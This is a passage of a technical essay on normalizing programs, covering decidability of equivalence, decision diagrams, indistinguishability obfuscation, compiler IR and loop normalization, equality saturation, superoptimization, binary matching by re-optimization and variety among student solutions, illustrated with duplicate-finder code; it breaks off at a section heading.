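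A deterministic automaton with a stack can check whether brackets match. Géraud Sénizergues proved that equivalence is still decidable for these machines, which won him the Gödel Prize. They therefore have a complete normal form too, found by searching all texts in order of length for the first equivalent one, although the known bounds on the difficulty of the equivalence test are towers of exponentials. If the machine may also guess its next move, equivalence becomes undecidable.

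### Decision diagrams and polynomials

Functions with a fixed number of yes-or-no inputs have another kind of normal form. An ordered binary decision diagram tests the inputs one at a time in a fixed order, branching on each answer until it reaches a final 0 or 1. Reducing a diagram means merging any two tests of the same input whose matching branches lead to the same places, and deleting any test whose two branches lead to the same place. Randal Bryant showed that each function has exactly one smallest diagram under a given order. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) notes that this diagram can be computed efficiently from any diagram of polynomial size.

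Two programmers might check a list of two two-bit numbers, x₁x₂ and y₁y₂, for a duplicate. One writes `x1 == y1 and x2 == y2`, and the other writes `not (x1 != y1 or x2 != y2)`. Both programs become the same diagram with six tests if the bits are tested in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂. In the order x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂, the diagram needs a separate branch for each value of the first number before it tests the second, which brings it to nine tests. With 32-bit numbers, the first order takes 96 tests and the second almost 13 billion. Everybody has to use the same order to be sure of getting the same diagram. For some functions, including the middle bit of a product of two numbers, the diagram grows exponentially under every order. The language also excludes inputs of varying length.

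Loop-free programs that only add, subtract and multiply integers have a normal form, which one finds as in school algebra by multiplying everything out and listing the terms in a fixed order. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, give the example of (x + y)¹⁶ − (x − y)¹⁶, which expands to eight terms, from 32x¹⁵y to 32xy¹⁵. Two such programs are equivalent exactly when they have the same expansion.

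This language can almost express the duplicate finder. The product (a − b)(a − c)(b − c) is zero exactly when two of the three numbers are equal, and it expands to six terms. For *n* numbers, the corresponding product has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 factors and expands to *n*! terms. With 20 numbers, there are 190 factors but about 2.4 quintillion terms. Comparing two such programs takes far less computation than normalizing them, because evaluating both at random numbers will almost certainly expose any difference. But the language has no comparisons or branches, so a program can't turn the product into `True` or `False`. Replacing (a − b) with (b − a) also changes the sign of the result, so the program is no longer equivalent even though it detects the same duplicates.

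### Identical to any feasible test

Boolean circuits are much more expressive than any of these languages. A circuit consists of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops, and circuits can compute every function on a fixed number of input bits. The alphabetically first of the smallest equivalent circuits is a complete normal form. But finding it by brute force means trying every input, and a circuit for lists of a thousand 32-bit integers has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Goldwasser and Rothblum note that an efficient method would exist if P = NP, which few researchers believe. Conversely, an efficient normal form for all circuits would imply P = NP, because it would decide circuit equivalence, which is coNP-complete.

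Cryptographers therefore aim for something weaker, which Jain and colleagues call a pseudocanonical form. The name comes from pseudorandom numbers, which no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Similarly, the outputs for two equivalent circuits may differ as long as no efficient algorithm can tell which output came from which circuit.

An *indistinguishability obfuscator*, or iO, is an efficient randomized algorithm that turns a circuit C into a circuit iO(C) with the same result on every input. Its security condition concerns any two equivalent circuits C₀ and C₁ with the same size and the same numbers of input and output bits. For every efficient algorithm D, the difference

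|Pr[D(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[D(iO(C₁)) = 1]|

must be negligible. This means that it eventually falls below 1/λᶜ for every constant c as λ grows, where λ is a number that sets the strength of the scheme. D may know both original circuits.

An efficient normal form would meet this condition perfectly, because iO(C₀) and iO(C₁) would be the same text. Without one, the obfuscator has to make random choices. If it always gave the same output for the same circuit, an attacker could run it on C₀ and C₁ and see which result matched.

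For lists of 1,024 numbers, the nested loops become a circuit with 523,776 equality tests. A standard sorting network uses 24,063 compare-and-swap steps, followed by 1,023 comparisons of neighbours. Someone would first have to pad the smaller circuit with useless gates until the two were the same size. After obfuscation, no efficient classifier could do noticeably better than chance at guessing which of the two it had been given. Obfuscation therefore hides the choice of algorithm, which an ordinary normalizer doesn't do.

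Goldwasser and Rothblum prove more generally that an efficient algorithm can compute nothing from iO(C) that it couldn't also compute from any other equivalent circuit of the same size as C. If even one such circuit contains no trace of the author, no efficient classifier can find a trace in the obfuscated one. But a characteristic bug would survive, since the obfuscator preserves behaviour exactly.

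Protection against attackers with unlimited computing power is almost certainly out of reach. Suppose equivalent formulas of equal size had exactly the same distribution of obfuscated outputs. To prove that a formula is never true, one could take an obviously contradictory formula of the same size and present two sets of random choices for which the obfuscator turns both formulas into the same text. Anyone could check this by running the obfuscator twice. Every formula that is never true would then have a short proof, so NP would equal coNP, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely. Goldwasser and Rothblum show that even nearly equal distributions would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, which is similarly unlikely.

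### The 2021 construction and its assumptions

Boaz Barak and six co-authors defined indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) in 2001, without knowing whether it was possible. They also proved that no obfuscator can achieve the stronger goal of reducing every program to a black box. For some programs, anyone can recover the source code from *any* equivalent program, but not efficiently from inputs and outputs alone. The first candidate for iO came in 2013, and for years afterwards researchers kept breaking the new assumptions behind such candidates. Barak reports that one early implementation turned a circuit of 16 OR gates into 31 gigabytes.

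Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, published at a conference in 2021, gave the first construction from assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. There are four:

- **Learning with errors (LWE):** linear equations with a small random error in each look random.
- **Learning parity with noise (LPN) over large fields:** linear equations look random if a small fraction of them contain errors of any size.
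- **A local pseudorandom generator:** some function stretches *n* random bits into polynomially more bits that look random, although each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits.
- **SXDH:** in two groups linked by a bilinear map, someone who sees gˣ and gʸ can't tell gˣʸ from a random element.

As before, "look random" means look random to an efficient algorithm. The proof also assumes that each problem is subexponentially hard, which is a stronger assumption than ordinary security requires.

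Earlier work had reduced iO to building a special pseudorandom generator. Part of its seed is public, and its output must be at most quadratic in the private part, because a bilinear map can multiply hidden values only once. Jain and colleagues took a local generator and published its seed masked with LPN noise. Few of the LPN equations contain errors, so computing with the masked seed gets only a small part of the output wrong, and a short private correction fixes it. In a later version, they dropped LWE and replaced SXDH with a related assumption about groups.

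The assumptions remain unproven, but they are a much better foundation than heuristic scrambling. Practical obfuscators such as Tigress have no comparable proof of security. Jain and colleagues report that attackers broke all 97 entries in a 2021 heuristic obfuscation contest before the contest ended.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

A large quantum computer would break the 2021 construction by solving the group problems. Lattice problems such as LWE are the usual replacement, but *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) reports that all the lattice-based candidates rely on new assumptions, many of them already broken. *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) proposes another candidate of this type.

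In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some lattice problems. It is not a practical threat, because the machine would need more atoms than the observable universe contains, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). The attack affects versions of LWE with extra algebraic structure. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says in CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* that it does not affect plain LWE, which the 2021 construction uses.

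Speed is the more immediate obstacle. Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation*, puts the running time of the schemes with the best security proofs above λ¹⁰, which is 10²⁰ for λ = 100, and λ is usually 100 or 120. He estimates in *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) that one of these schemes would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. Diamond iO (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) is much faster but relies on less tested assumptions, and Buterin still considered it infeasible in July 2026. PSE's roadmap for its own implementation work set a target of 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026, which is enough for a list of two 32-bit integers.

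*Obfuscation (Part III)* (Buterin, 2026) describes a third approach, local mixing, which adds junk gates to a circuit and repeatedly replaces small pieces of it with different gates that do the same thing. A normalizer makes such replacements to bring programs closer to a standard form, whereas local mixing makes them to destroy any recognizable structure. Local mixing's security doesn't reduce to any known hard problem, and Buterin calls it a risky bet.

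*Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Lu, Mazor and colleagues, 2026) proves that an efficient and secure iO must add on the order of s/log s gates to circuits of size s, unless NP problems have efficient randomized algorithms.

A circuit also accepts inputs of only one length, so a duplicate finder for 1,024 numbers can't read a list of 1,025. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) constructs an obfuscator for programs with inputs of unbounded length. It guarantees security only for pairs with a proof of equivalence in PV, a weak formal theory for reasoning about efficient computation. Because equivalence is undecidable for programs with unbounded inputs, some equivalent pairs have no such proof, and the guarantee doesn't cover them. The proof for the nested loops and the sort uses only simple induction along a list, so it probably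 fits within PV. Earlier constructions of this kind needed iO for circuits with subexponential security, but this one needs only polynomial security and other standard assumptions.

Even a fast iO would be a poor normalizer for training data. Obfuscating the same circuit twice normally gives two different texts, so one couldn't find repeated programs by comparing the outputs. The output is also unreadable. It hides whether a program used nested loops or a sorting network as thoroughly as it hides the author, so a model couldn't learn either method from it. The model could learn what the circuits compute by running them, but running the original programs gives the same inputs and outputs with a tiny fraction of the computation.

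## What working normalizers merge, layer by layer

A working normalizer applies a fixed set of behaviour-preserving rewrite rules. Two programs merge only if the rules turn both into the same text. How often that happens depends on whether the rules work on source text, syntax trees, IR or machine code.

Two more versions of the nested-loop duplicate finder help to show the differences. The *while variant* uses `while` loops, swaps the sides of the comparison, and contains a variable that it never uses:

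```python
def has_duplicate(data):
    n = len(data)
    found = False
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        j = i + 1
        while j < n:
            if data[j] == data[i]:
                return True
            j += 1
        i += 1
    return False
```

The *gap variant* loops over the distance between two positions instead of over the later position:

```python
def has_duplicate(items):
    for start in range(len(items)):
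        for gap in range(1, len(items) - start):
            if items[start] == items[start + gap]:
                return True
    return False
```

Both compare the same pairs in the same order as the original nested loops. With the sorting and hash versions, that makes five different texts.

### Formatting and renaming

A formatter parses a program and prints it in one fixed layout. A renamer then replaces the variable names with `v0`, `v1` and so on, in order of appearance. If somebody retyped the original nested loops with other names and odd spacing, these two steps would turn both versions into the same text.

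Even renaming can't be applied to every name. A normalizer has to keep Python's built-in names, such as `len` and `range`, and the function's own name if other files call it. Renaming parameters is also risky, because a caller may write `has_duplicate(numbers=[3, 1])`, which fails if the parameter is now called `v0`.

None of the five programs merge at this layer, though the original and the gap variant now differ in only two lines.

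### Rewriting the syntax tree

Four rules on the AST are enough to merge the while variant with the original:

- turn every `for` loop over a `range` into a `while` loop
- compute a repeated `len(v0)` once, before the loops
- put the two sides of `==` in alphabetical order
- delete assignments to variables that nothing reads

After another round of renaming, both programs read:

```python
def has_duplicate(v0):
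    v1 = len(v0)
    v2 = 0
    while v2 < v1:
        v3 = v2 + 1
        while v3 < v1:
            if v0[v2] == v0[v3]:
                return True
            v3 += 1
        v2 += 1
    return False
```

Each rule is safe only under certain conditions. If a `for` loop contains `continue`, which skips to the next iteration, a careless translation also skips the line that advances the counter, and the program never halts. Computing the length once is wrong if the loop adds items to the list. Swapping the sides of `==` is harmless for integers, but Python lets a class define its own comparison, which could print a message or raise an error. The syntax tree doesn't record the types of values, so the normalizer has to infer or assume them.

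The gap variant is still separate, because its inner counter starts at 1 and the original's starts at `i + 1`. One could add a rule for this, and more rules for loops that count down or in steps of two, but compilers have a more systematic method.

### Normal forms inside a compiler

Compilers normalize programs to make later work easier. In GraalVM, a compiler for Java and other languages, later optimization phases rely on an earlier phase to minimize the number of forms a program can take, according to *A Formal Semantics of the GraalVM Intermediate Representation* (2021). A later phase with a rule for `x * 2` then doesn't need another for `2 * x`.

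The most widely studied compiler IR is that of LLVM, the open-source toolkit behind the C compiler Clang. From here on, the duplicate finders are therefore in C, and the function receives an array `a` and its length `n`. In slightly simplified form, the inner loop of the original becomes:

```llvm
inner:
  %j    = phi i64 [ %first, %outer ], [ %next, %step ]
  %more = icmp slt i64 %j, %n
  br i1 %more, label %compare, label %done
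compare:
  %p    = getelementptr i32, ptr %a, i64 %i
  %x    = load i32, ptr %p
  %q    = getelementptr i32, ptr %a, i64 %j
  %y    = load i32, ptr %q
  %same = icmp eq i32 %x, %y
  br i1 %same, label %found, label %step
step:
  %next = add i64 %j, 1
  br label %inner
```

This is static single assignment form, or SSA, in which every variable gets its value at one place in the code. A loop counter changes, so it needs a `phi` instruction. Here `phi` sets `%j` to `%first`, which is *i* + 1, when control arrives from the outer loop, and to `%next` when it arrives from the previous iteration. The `getelementptr` lines compute addresses, `icmp` compares values and `br` jumps.

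SSA removes many differences without a separate rule for each. A `for` loop and a `while` loop produce the same blocks and jumps. If a programmer copies `a[i]` into a variable called `current` just before comparing it, the copy disappears, because `current` is only another name for `%x`.

Value numbering removes repeated calculations. It gives each calculation a number, and two instructions get the same number if they apply the same operation to operands with the same numbers. The compiler can then delete one of them. In C, the gap variant would naturally test `i + gap < n` and then read `a[i + gap]`, and value numbering reduces the two additions to one.

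LLVM's documentation describes a standard form for loops, with a single counter that starts at zero and goes up by one. In its example, a loop that starts at 7 and runs while `i*i < 1000` becomes a loop from 0 to 25. In this form, the inner loops of the original and the gap variant both count *k* up from 0 until it equals *n* − *i* − 1. The original reads position (*i* + 1) + *k*, and the gap variant reads *i* + (*k* + 1). Another pass arranges sums in a fixed order, so these expressions can also become the same.

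In theory, then, all three nested-loop programs merge at this layer. A real compiler may still leave small differences because it applies such forms only where they help optimization.

The same documentation lists forms for simple arithmetic. Constants go on the right. The expressions `x + x` and `x * 2` both become a shift of `x` by one bit, and adding 1 twice becomes adding 2.

LLVM also has a pass called `normalize`, which helps developers compare two versions of a program that have been optimized differently. The commit log of LLVM (2024) dates its first version to October 2024. According to the note in LLVM's repository, the pass reorders instructions within a function, renames them after their operands, and sorts the operands of operations such as addition. The options in LLVM's *IRNormalizer.h* cover only changes of this kind. The pass would merge `x + y` with `y + x`, but not a counter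 that starts at 1 with one that starts at *i* + 1.

*A Priori Loop Nest Normalization* (2024) goes further and normalizes whole nests of loops. IR contains only instructions and jumps, so the method first has to reconstruct the loops, array shapes and dependencies. It then represents them as a tree of loops and calculations, with formulas for each loop counter's range and for each memory access.

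A few compilers come with proofs that their rewrites are safe. The compiler in *Program Analysis with Prophecy and History Variables in the Nexis Compiler* (2026) has computer-checked proofs that passes such as constant propagation preserve whether a program halts, runs forever, or faults. A normalizer must preserve these same behaviors to meet the first condition for a normal form.

IR normalization reduces the original five texts to three. The sorting version calls a library routine to sort the array, the hash version calls routines that manage a table, and the nested-loop version calls no routines.

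### Full optimization to machine code

With all optimizations on, a compiler can merge programs that look very different. *You can't fool the optimiser* (Godbolt, 2025) presents four deliberately odd functions that add two unsigned integers, including one with a `while` loop and one with recursion. Each compiles to a single `add` instruction. The compiler simplifies the loop to "increase y by x, then return y", which is the same calculation as `x + y`, rather than looking it up in a list of odd ways to add numbers.

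Translation to machine code also discards information, such as variable types, function boundaries and control structures (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026, *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*). Enough remains that researchers have attributed some optimized programs to their authors. Anyone who can read machine code could also easily tell the three duplicate finders apart, because full optimization makes each one faster without changing its method.

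### Why the three methods stay separate

An optimizer mostly makes small changes, and it needs only a few facts to justify each one. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) describes the typical rule as a precondition, a short sequence of instructions, and a better sequence that does the same thing whenever the precondition holds. For example, a rule may replace a division by 8 with a shift if the number is not negative. The LLVM pass that applies most of these rules contains over 50,000 lines of handwritten code.

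To replace the nested loops with a hash set, the compiler would have to infer from the whole function that the loops return `true` exactly when two positions hold equal numbers. It has no rule for this task, and no sequence of its ordinary small improvements turns nested loops into a hash set.

Memory makes the replacement harder still. The standard C sorting routine, like `arr.sort()` in Python, rearranges the caller's array, so the compiler can't freely remove a sort or add one. It could sort a copy, but allocating the copy may fail where the nested loops would have succeeded.

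The nested loops also stop reading the array as soon as they find a duplicate. Suppose the array begins 7, 7 and holds ten numbers, but the caller passes 1,000 as its length by mistake. The loops return `true` after reading two numbers, while a sort would read far past the end and might crash. A compiler can't rule this case out from the function alone, because the code doesn't specify the array's real length.

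Smaller rewrites have similar limits. LLVM moves a memory read out of a loop only if it can show that nothing in the loop writes to the same location. It deletes a useless loop only if it can compute a finite number of iterations. It normally doesn't reorder floating-point additions, because rounding makes (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 slightly different from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3).

Even if the replacement were legal, the compiler would have to decide whether to make it. Nested loops are faster than a hash set on a list of three numbers but far slower on a list of a million, and the compiler can't tell from the function how long the list will be. A language model asked to rewrite the program could switch methods anyway, but an optimizer has to justify every step.

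### Where compilers do replace the algorithm

There are exceptions. In *When compilers surprise you*, another post from 2025, Godbolt compiles a loop that adds up the integers below a given number *v*. The compiler GCC keeps the loop and adds two numbers per round. Clang removes the loop and calculates

*v* + (*v* − 1)(*v* − 2)/2 − 1,

which equals *v*(*v* − 1)/2. The time no longer grows with *v*.

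LLVM's documentation explains how general rules can do this. If the compiler can work out how many times a loop runs, it can often express a variable's final value as a formula and calculate it after the loop. If the loop does nothing else that matters, another pass deletes it.

This doesn't necessarily merge the loop with a program in which somebody typed the formula `v * (v - 1) / 2`. With 32-bit integers, that formula overflows from *v* = 46,342 onwards, because the product is too big before it is halved. The loop gives correct answers up to 65,536, so the two programs are not equivalent. Godbolt suspects that Clang's odd-looking formula is partly a way to avoid overflow.

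Compilers also recognize a few common tasks, or *idioms*. *Pop goes the...population count?*, also by Godbolt, discusses counting the 1-bits in a number. Subtracting 1 from 11010100 gives 11010011, and keeping only the bits that are 1 in both gives 11010000, which is the original without its lowest 1-bit. A loop can repeat this until the number is zero, and the number of rounds is the number of 1-bits. If the target processor has an instruction for counting bits, GCC and Clang replace the entire loop with that instruction.

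This works only for some ways of writing the loop. The simplest version checks each of the 64 bits in turn, and LLVM did not recognize it when Gorakh (2025), in *[LoopIdiom] Recognize naive popcount loop pattern* proposed a patch to do so. The two loops use different algorithms, since one runs once per 1-bit and the other always runs 64 times. A compiler that recognizes both erases the choice of algorithm, but somebody has to write a recognizer for each.

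The development version of LLVM has recognizers for loops that copy memory, measure the length of a string, or calculate a CRC, a checksum that detects transmission errors. These also require information about memory. A loop that sets `a[i+1]` to `a[i]` looks like copying, but it fills the array with its first value because each round reads what the previous one wrote.

Recursion is the most general exception. Someone might write the duplicate finder like this:

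```c
bool has_duplicate(const int *a, long n) {
    if (n < 2) return false;
    for (long j = 1; j < n; j++)
        if (a[0] == a[j]) return true;
    return has_duplicate(a + 1, n - 1);
}
```

The function compares the first number with all the others, then calls itself on the rest of the array. Since the call is the last thing it does, the compiler can replace it with a jump back to the start, turning the recursion into an outer loop. The result can be very close to the nested-loop version. Godbolt's example in *Chasing your tail* is the recursive form of Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor. By keeping a running product, LLVM can also convert the usual recursive factorial, even though the multiplication comes after the call.

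### Equality saturation

Ordinary optimizers discard the old program each time they apply a rule, so the order of the rules matters. Suppose a program contains `(x * 2) / 2` and overflow is impossible. If one rule first turns the multiplication into a shift, another rule that cancels a multiplication against a division no longer matches.

*Equality saturation* avoids this by keeping both forms in an *e-graph*, which groups equivalent expressions into classes. The operands of an expression in an e-graph are classes, not particular expressions, so a small graph can represent a huge number of programs. For example, the sum of ten different variables can be written in about 17.6 billion ways, counting every order and placement of brackets. An e-graph can represent them all with 1,023 classes, one for each non-empty selection of variables, containing about 57,000 entries in total.

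*Optimism in Equality Saturation* (Arbore, Cheung and Willsey, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The optimizer puts the original program into the e-graph, then looks for expressions that match the left side of a rule. For each match, it adds the right side to the same class and keeps the left. New equalities can imply others. If *b* equals *c*, then *b* + 1 and *c* + 1 also belong in the same class. Once no rule adds anything new, the graph is saturated, and the optimizer extracts the program that scores best on some measure.

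This would be a very good normalizer if it always finished. If every rule works in both directions, a saturated graph contains every program that the rules can prove equal to the original. Two programs connected by the rules would then have the same best-ranked form, given a fixed way to break ties. But many rule sets never saturate, and Arbore and colleagues note that applications often stop after a timeout. *SkyEgg* (2025), which uses the method to design hardware, also sets a time limit. When the search stops early, it may have explored different parts of the space for two equivalent programs and so produce different results.

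Loops are difficult because the value of a loop variable depends on itself. If a counter starts at 1 and each round adds 5, it is always positive. An analysis that needs facts about the operands before it can compute the result can't establish this, because one of the operands is the counter's own previous value. Earlier systems also had trouble merging two copies of the same loop in one e-graph. Arbore and colleagues solve both problems in a prototype by assuming a fact about the loop and correcting it if necessary, but they tested its precision only on example programs.

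Memory and output operations cause another problem because their order matters. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice in a row, a rule can mark the second write as redundant. The e-graph then treats the memory states after the first and second writes as interchangeable, and mixing them can give a "program" in which two writes both start from the same state, so neither comes first. *Efficient Extraction for Effectful E-Graphs* (Flatt, Pal and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding even one properly ordered program in an arbitrary e-graph is NP-complete. An optimizer can always return the program it started with, but without any improvement.

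Their algorithm groups sequences of writes and other effects that make the same values available, and keeps only the most efficient sequence in each group. Its running time is proportional to *kn*², where *n* is the size of the e-graph and *k* the largest number of groups in any class. In their experiments, *k* averaged about 33, and extraction was 520 times as fast as with a general-purpose solver. The prototype compiles whole benchmark programs in Bril, a small language for compiler teaching and research, and produces code comparable to LLVM's. This goes well beyond optimizing single formulas, but the benchmarks are still far from large applications.

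Equality saturation finds two programs equivalent only if its rules connect them. Given a rule that equates the nested loops with the hash set, it would keep both and select one. Otherwise, it would store a great many versions of the nested loops.

### Superoptimization

*Superoptimization* searches for a new sequence of instructions instead of applying rules. Alexia Massalin introduced it in 1987 with a program that tried machine-code sequences in order of length until one did the same job as the original. It could find sequences of up to about a dozen instructions.

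The limit exists because there are too many candidates to test. With 100 choices for each instruction, there are 10²⁰ sequences of ten instructions, and testing a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years. Later systems use random or learned search instead of testing every sequence. In 2023, DeepMind's AlphaDev shortened a routine for sorting three numbers from 18 instructions to 17, and one for sorting five numbers from 46 to 42.

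A superoptimizer runs each candidate on a few test inputs, which eliminates nearly all of them, and then tries to prove the survivors equivalent to the original. For code without loops, equivalence can always be checked in principle, because a fixed number of registers can hold only finitely many values. That guarantee does not hold for loops over arrays of any length. A superoptimizer could therefore shorten the comparison inside the nested loops, but the hash version has loops of its own and is far longer than the sequences these tools search.

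### Optimizing again to match binaries

Security researchers use compilers as normalizers to find copies of vulnerable code. Other programs may contain the same vulnerable library function, compiled with a different compiler or for a different processor. *Similarity of Binaries through re-Optimization* (David, Partush and Yahav, 2017) presents GitZ, a tool that finds these copies by optimizing the machine code again.

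GitZ translates each function back into LLVM's IR and cuts it into *strands*. A strand contains the instructions that compute one value within a *basic block*, a stretch of code without jumps. GitZ runs LLVM's optimizer on each strand separately and numbers the registers in order. It then compares the resulting texts, giving rare strands more weight than common ones.

One of their examples comes from the encryption library OpenSSL. The Intel version and the unoptimized ARM version both add 1 to a value, subtract the sum from another value, and check whether the result is −2. The Intel version compares the result with −2, while the ARM version uses an instruction that adds 2 and checks for zero. The optimizer turns both checks into an addition of 2, and after renaming, the two strands are identical.

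Researchers searched half a million compiled functions for nine known vulnerabilities, each present in 44 compiled versions. In eight of the nine searches, all 44 versions ranked above every unrelated function. In the search for Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, 52 unrelated functions ranked above one of the true matches.

They also tested the method with parts switched off, using an accuracy score in which 1 is perfect. The score was 0.878 with neither the optimizer nor renaming, 0.875 with the optimizer alone, 0.954 with renaming alone, and 0.978 with both. The optimizer helped only after renaming had removed the arbitrary differences between registers.

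GitZ doesn't make whole functions identical. For one function in the download tool wget, the outputs of two versions of Clang shared 40 strands, but those of Clang and GCC shared only 19, partly because GCC divided the code into different blocks. *VEXIR2Vec* (2023) also normalizes jump-free stretches of code, then converts them into vectors so that near matches count.

In *ReGraph*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) re-optimize entire functions. They compiled one program for four types of processor, both without optimization and at the highest level, `-O3`. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard tool rated the similarity of matching functions across these two levels at 0.362 on average. After they translated everything to IR, optimized it again and recompiled it for one processor, the average rose to 0.626. That is still well below 1, even though the matching functions came from the same source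 code, so a compiler can't be expected to routinely make independently written programs identical.

The opposite approach is to undo the optimization. *ATLAS* (2026) uses the IR that Clang produces before optimizing as the standard form, and tries to recover it from fully optimized machine code. In its tests, general-purpose language models had difficulty recovering this IR from raw machine code.

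### When optimization increases the differences

Some optimizations make programs less alike because they can completely change the structure of the code. A compiler may unroll a loop so that each round handles four numbers, copy a short function into every place that calls it, or use instructions that process several numbers at once.

Ren, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Unleashing the Hidden Power of Compiler Optimization on Binary Code Difference*, searched for compiler settings that make a program look as different as possible from its unoptimized version. Their settings produced a larger difference than `-O3` for every program they tried, by an average of 18% with LLVM and 15% with GCC. With GCC, the average difference score between a program's unoptimized version and the one built with their settings was 0.77 out of 1, close to the 0.79 between two unrelated software packages.

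Anyone who uses a compiler as a normalizer therefore has to keep the same compiler, version and settings throughout. Even then, more optimization doesn't always bring programs closer together. If a loop contains a condition that never changes while the loop runs, LLVM can test the condition once and create a separate loop for each outcome, but only if the resulting code stays below a size limit. Two variants that differ by one leftover instruction can fall on opposite sides of that limit, and then LLVM creates the separate loops in only one of them.

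## Algorithm, data structure and decomposition: how far independent solutions differ

A compiler leaves the nested loops, the sort and the hash set as three different programs. But these are textbook answers, and real solutions might differ much less if most people chose the same method. Programming courses are a good place to check, because hundreds or thousands of people solve the same small task and automatic tests mark their answers. Researchers have been grouping such solutions for over a decade, mostly to help teachers give feedback to large classes.

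### Three kinds of choice

The *method* is the idea a program uses to get from the input to the answer. The duplicate finders use three methods: comparing every pair, bringing equal values together, and recording the values already read.

The *data structure* is the form in which a program keeps its values. Someone could use the method of the hash version but remember the numbers in a plain list:

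```python
def has_duplicate(xs):
    seen = []
    for x in xs:
        if x in seen:
            return True
        seen.append(x)
    return False
```

Only two lines have changed. But Python now has to search `seen` from the beginning for every number, so the running time grows with *n*² again.

*Decomposition* is the division of a program into functions, and of its work into passes over the data. Another programmer might split the sorting version in two:

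```python
def neighbours_match(ys):
    return any(a == b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))

def has_duplicate(xs):
    return neighbours_match(sorted(xs))
```

Two programmers who both sort the data and compare neighbours can still divide the work differently. A compiler can often undo a division into functions by copying short functions into their callers. A division into passes over the data is harder to undo. If one programmer first makes a clean copy of the data and the other skips bad entries as they come up, their programs will usually still differ after optimization.

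These kinds of choice overlap, because changing the data structure can also change the algorithm. The list version above compares each number with all the earlier ones, which are the same pairs that the nested loops compare.

When a program searches a graph, the data structure can determine the algorithm. *SemCluster* (Perry, Kim and colleagues, 2019) discusses student programs that explore a maze. If a program keeps the places it has reached on a stack, which returns the newest entry first, it follows one path as far as it goes before trying another (depth-first search). If it uses a queue, which returns the oldest entry first, it visits all the nearby places before the distant ones (breadth-first search).

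### Recursion, loops and other borderline cases

It is not obvious whether recursion and iteration are different algorithms or two ways to write the same one. An MIT online course asked students to compute a power iteratively, by repeated multiplication. *OverCode* (Glassman, Scott and colleagues, 2015) reports that 60 of 3,842 accepted solutions were recursive anyway. Such a solution returns `base * power(base, exp - 1)`, so it performs essentially the same multiplications as a loop.

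If a compiler can turn this recursion into a loop, the two versions differ only in phrasing. But some of the teaching assistants and other programmers who tried OverCode thought the automatic tests had a bug because they accepted recursive solutions to an exercise about loops. SemCluster, a tool by Perry and colleagues, also puts recursive and iterative solutions in separate groups for an exercise on checking whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

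A different recursive solution could compute the 1,000th power by squaring the 500th, and compute the 500th in the same way. That takes about 15 multiplications instead of 1,000. This is a different method, even if the programmer writes it as a loop. It therefore seems best to compare the operations that programs perform, rather than whether they use recursion. The choice between recursion and a loop is a matter of phrasing if both programs perform the same operations on the same values, and a choice of algorithm otherwise.

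Even this rule gives awkward answers for very small differences. Rivers and Koedinger, in *Automatic Generation of Programming Feedback*, describe an exercise that numbers playing cards from 0 to 51, with all the clubs first, then the diamonds, hearts and spades. The usual way to find the suit is to divide the number by 13 and round down. One student instead subtracted the card's position within its suit, which leaves 0, 13, 26 or 39, and took the remainder after division by 4. Those remainders are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the result is the same. The operations differ, but few people would call this a different algorithm. The two formulas also agree only on valid cards. For the number 52, division gives 4 and the student's formula gives 0, so a normalizer could merge them only if it knew the range of the input.

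A purely mechanical definition avoids such judgements. *Clustering MOOC Programming Solutions to Diversify Their Presentation to Students* (Artser, Tigina and colleagues, 2024) calls two pieces of code algorithmically the same if one can be turned into the other by common transformations that can be applied without understanding the code. Under this definition, a solution that leaves out two unnecessary calls to Python's `list` function is algorithmically different from one that includes them, because those calls could matter in another program. The definition is easy to automate, but which solutions count as the same depends on which transformations the tool includes.

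### A taxonomy of correct answers

Luxton-Reilly, Denny and colleagues (2013), in *On the Differences Between Correct Student Solutions*, sorted the differences between Java programs into three levels:

- *Structure* is the control flow graph, which shows the program's blocks of code and the possible jumps between them.
- *Syntax* is the sequence of token types within those blocks, where every variable name counts as the same type of token.
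- *Presentation* covers names, spacing and other surface details.

The study compares syntax only between programs with the same structure, and presentation only between programs that also have the same syntax. Even an exercise that asked for the sum of two integers produced differences in syntax. Some students returned `a + b` directly, while others first stored the result in a variable, with or without brackets around the sum.

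They then grouped correct solutions to ten introductory-course exercises by structure alone. The 132 solutions to an exercise on reversing an array had only six structures. The most common one, with 101 solutions, created a new array and filled it in a loop. Another 17 swapped elements within the original array.

An exercise on weekly pay produced far more variety, with 58 structures among 179 solutions. Workers earned a base rate plus a bonus for each year of age over 20, up to the age of 40, and double pay for overtime. The instructor limited the bonus with Java's minimum and maximum functions and needed no branches. One student wrote out the whole calculation three times, once each for workers aged up to 20, 21 to 40, and over 40. Only five students' solutions had the same structure as the instructor's.

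Most of this variety comes from different ways of arranging a few conditions, rather than from 58 different algorithms. Comparing control flow can also miss a real difference in method. Suppose someone writes the sorting and hash versions of the duplicate finder in Java, each with an ordinary counter loop. Both programs consist of some preparation, a loop, a test that may return `true`, and a step that moves on to the next number. Their control flow graphs are identical, so the taxonomy would treat the choice between sorting and hashing as a difference in syntax. The version with nested loops would have a different structure from both.

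### How many groups remain

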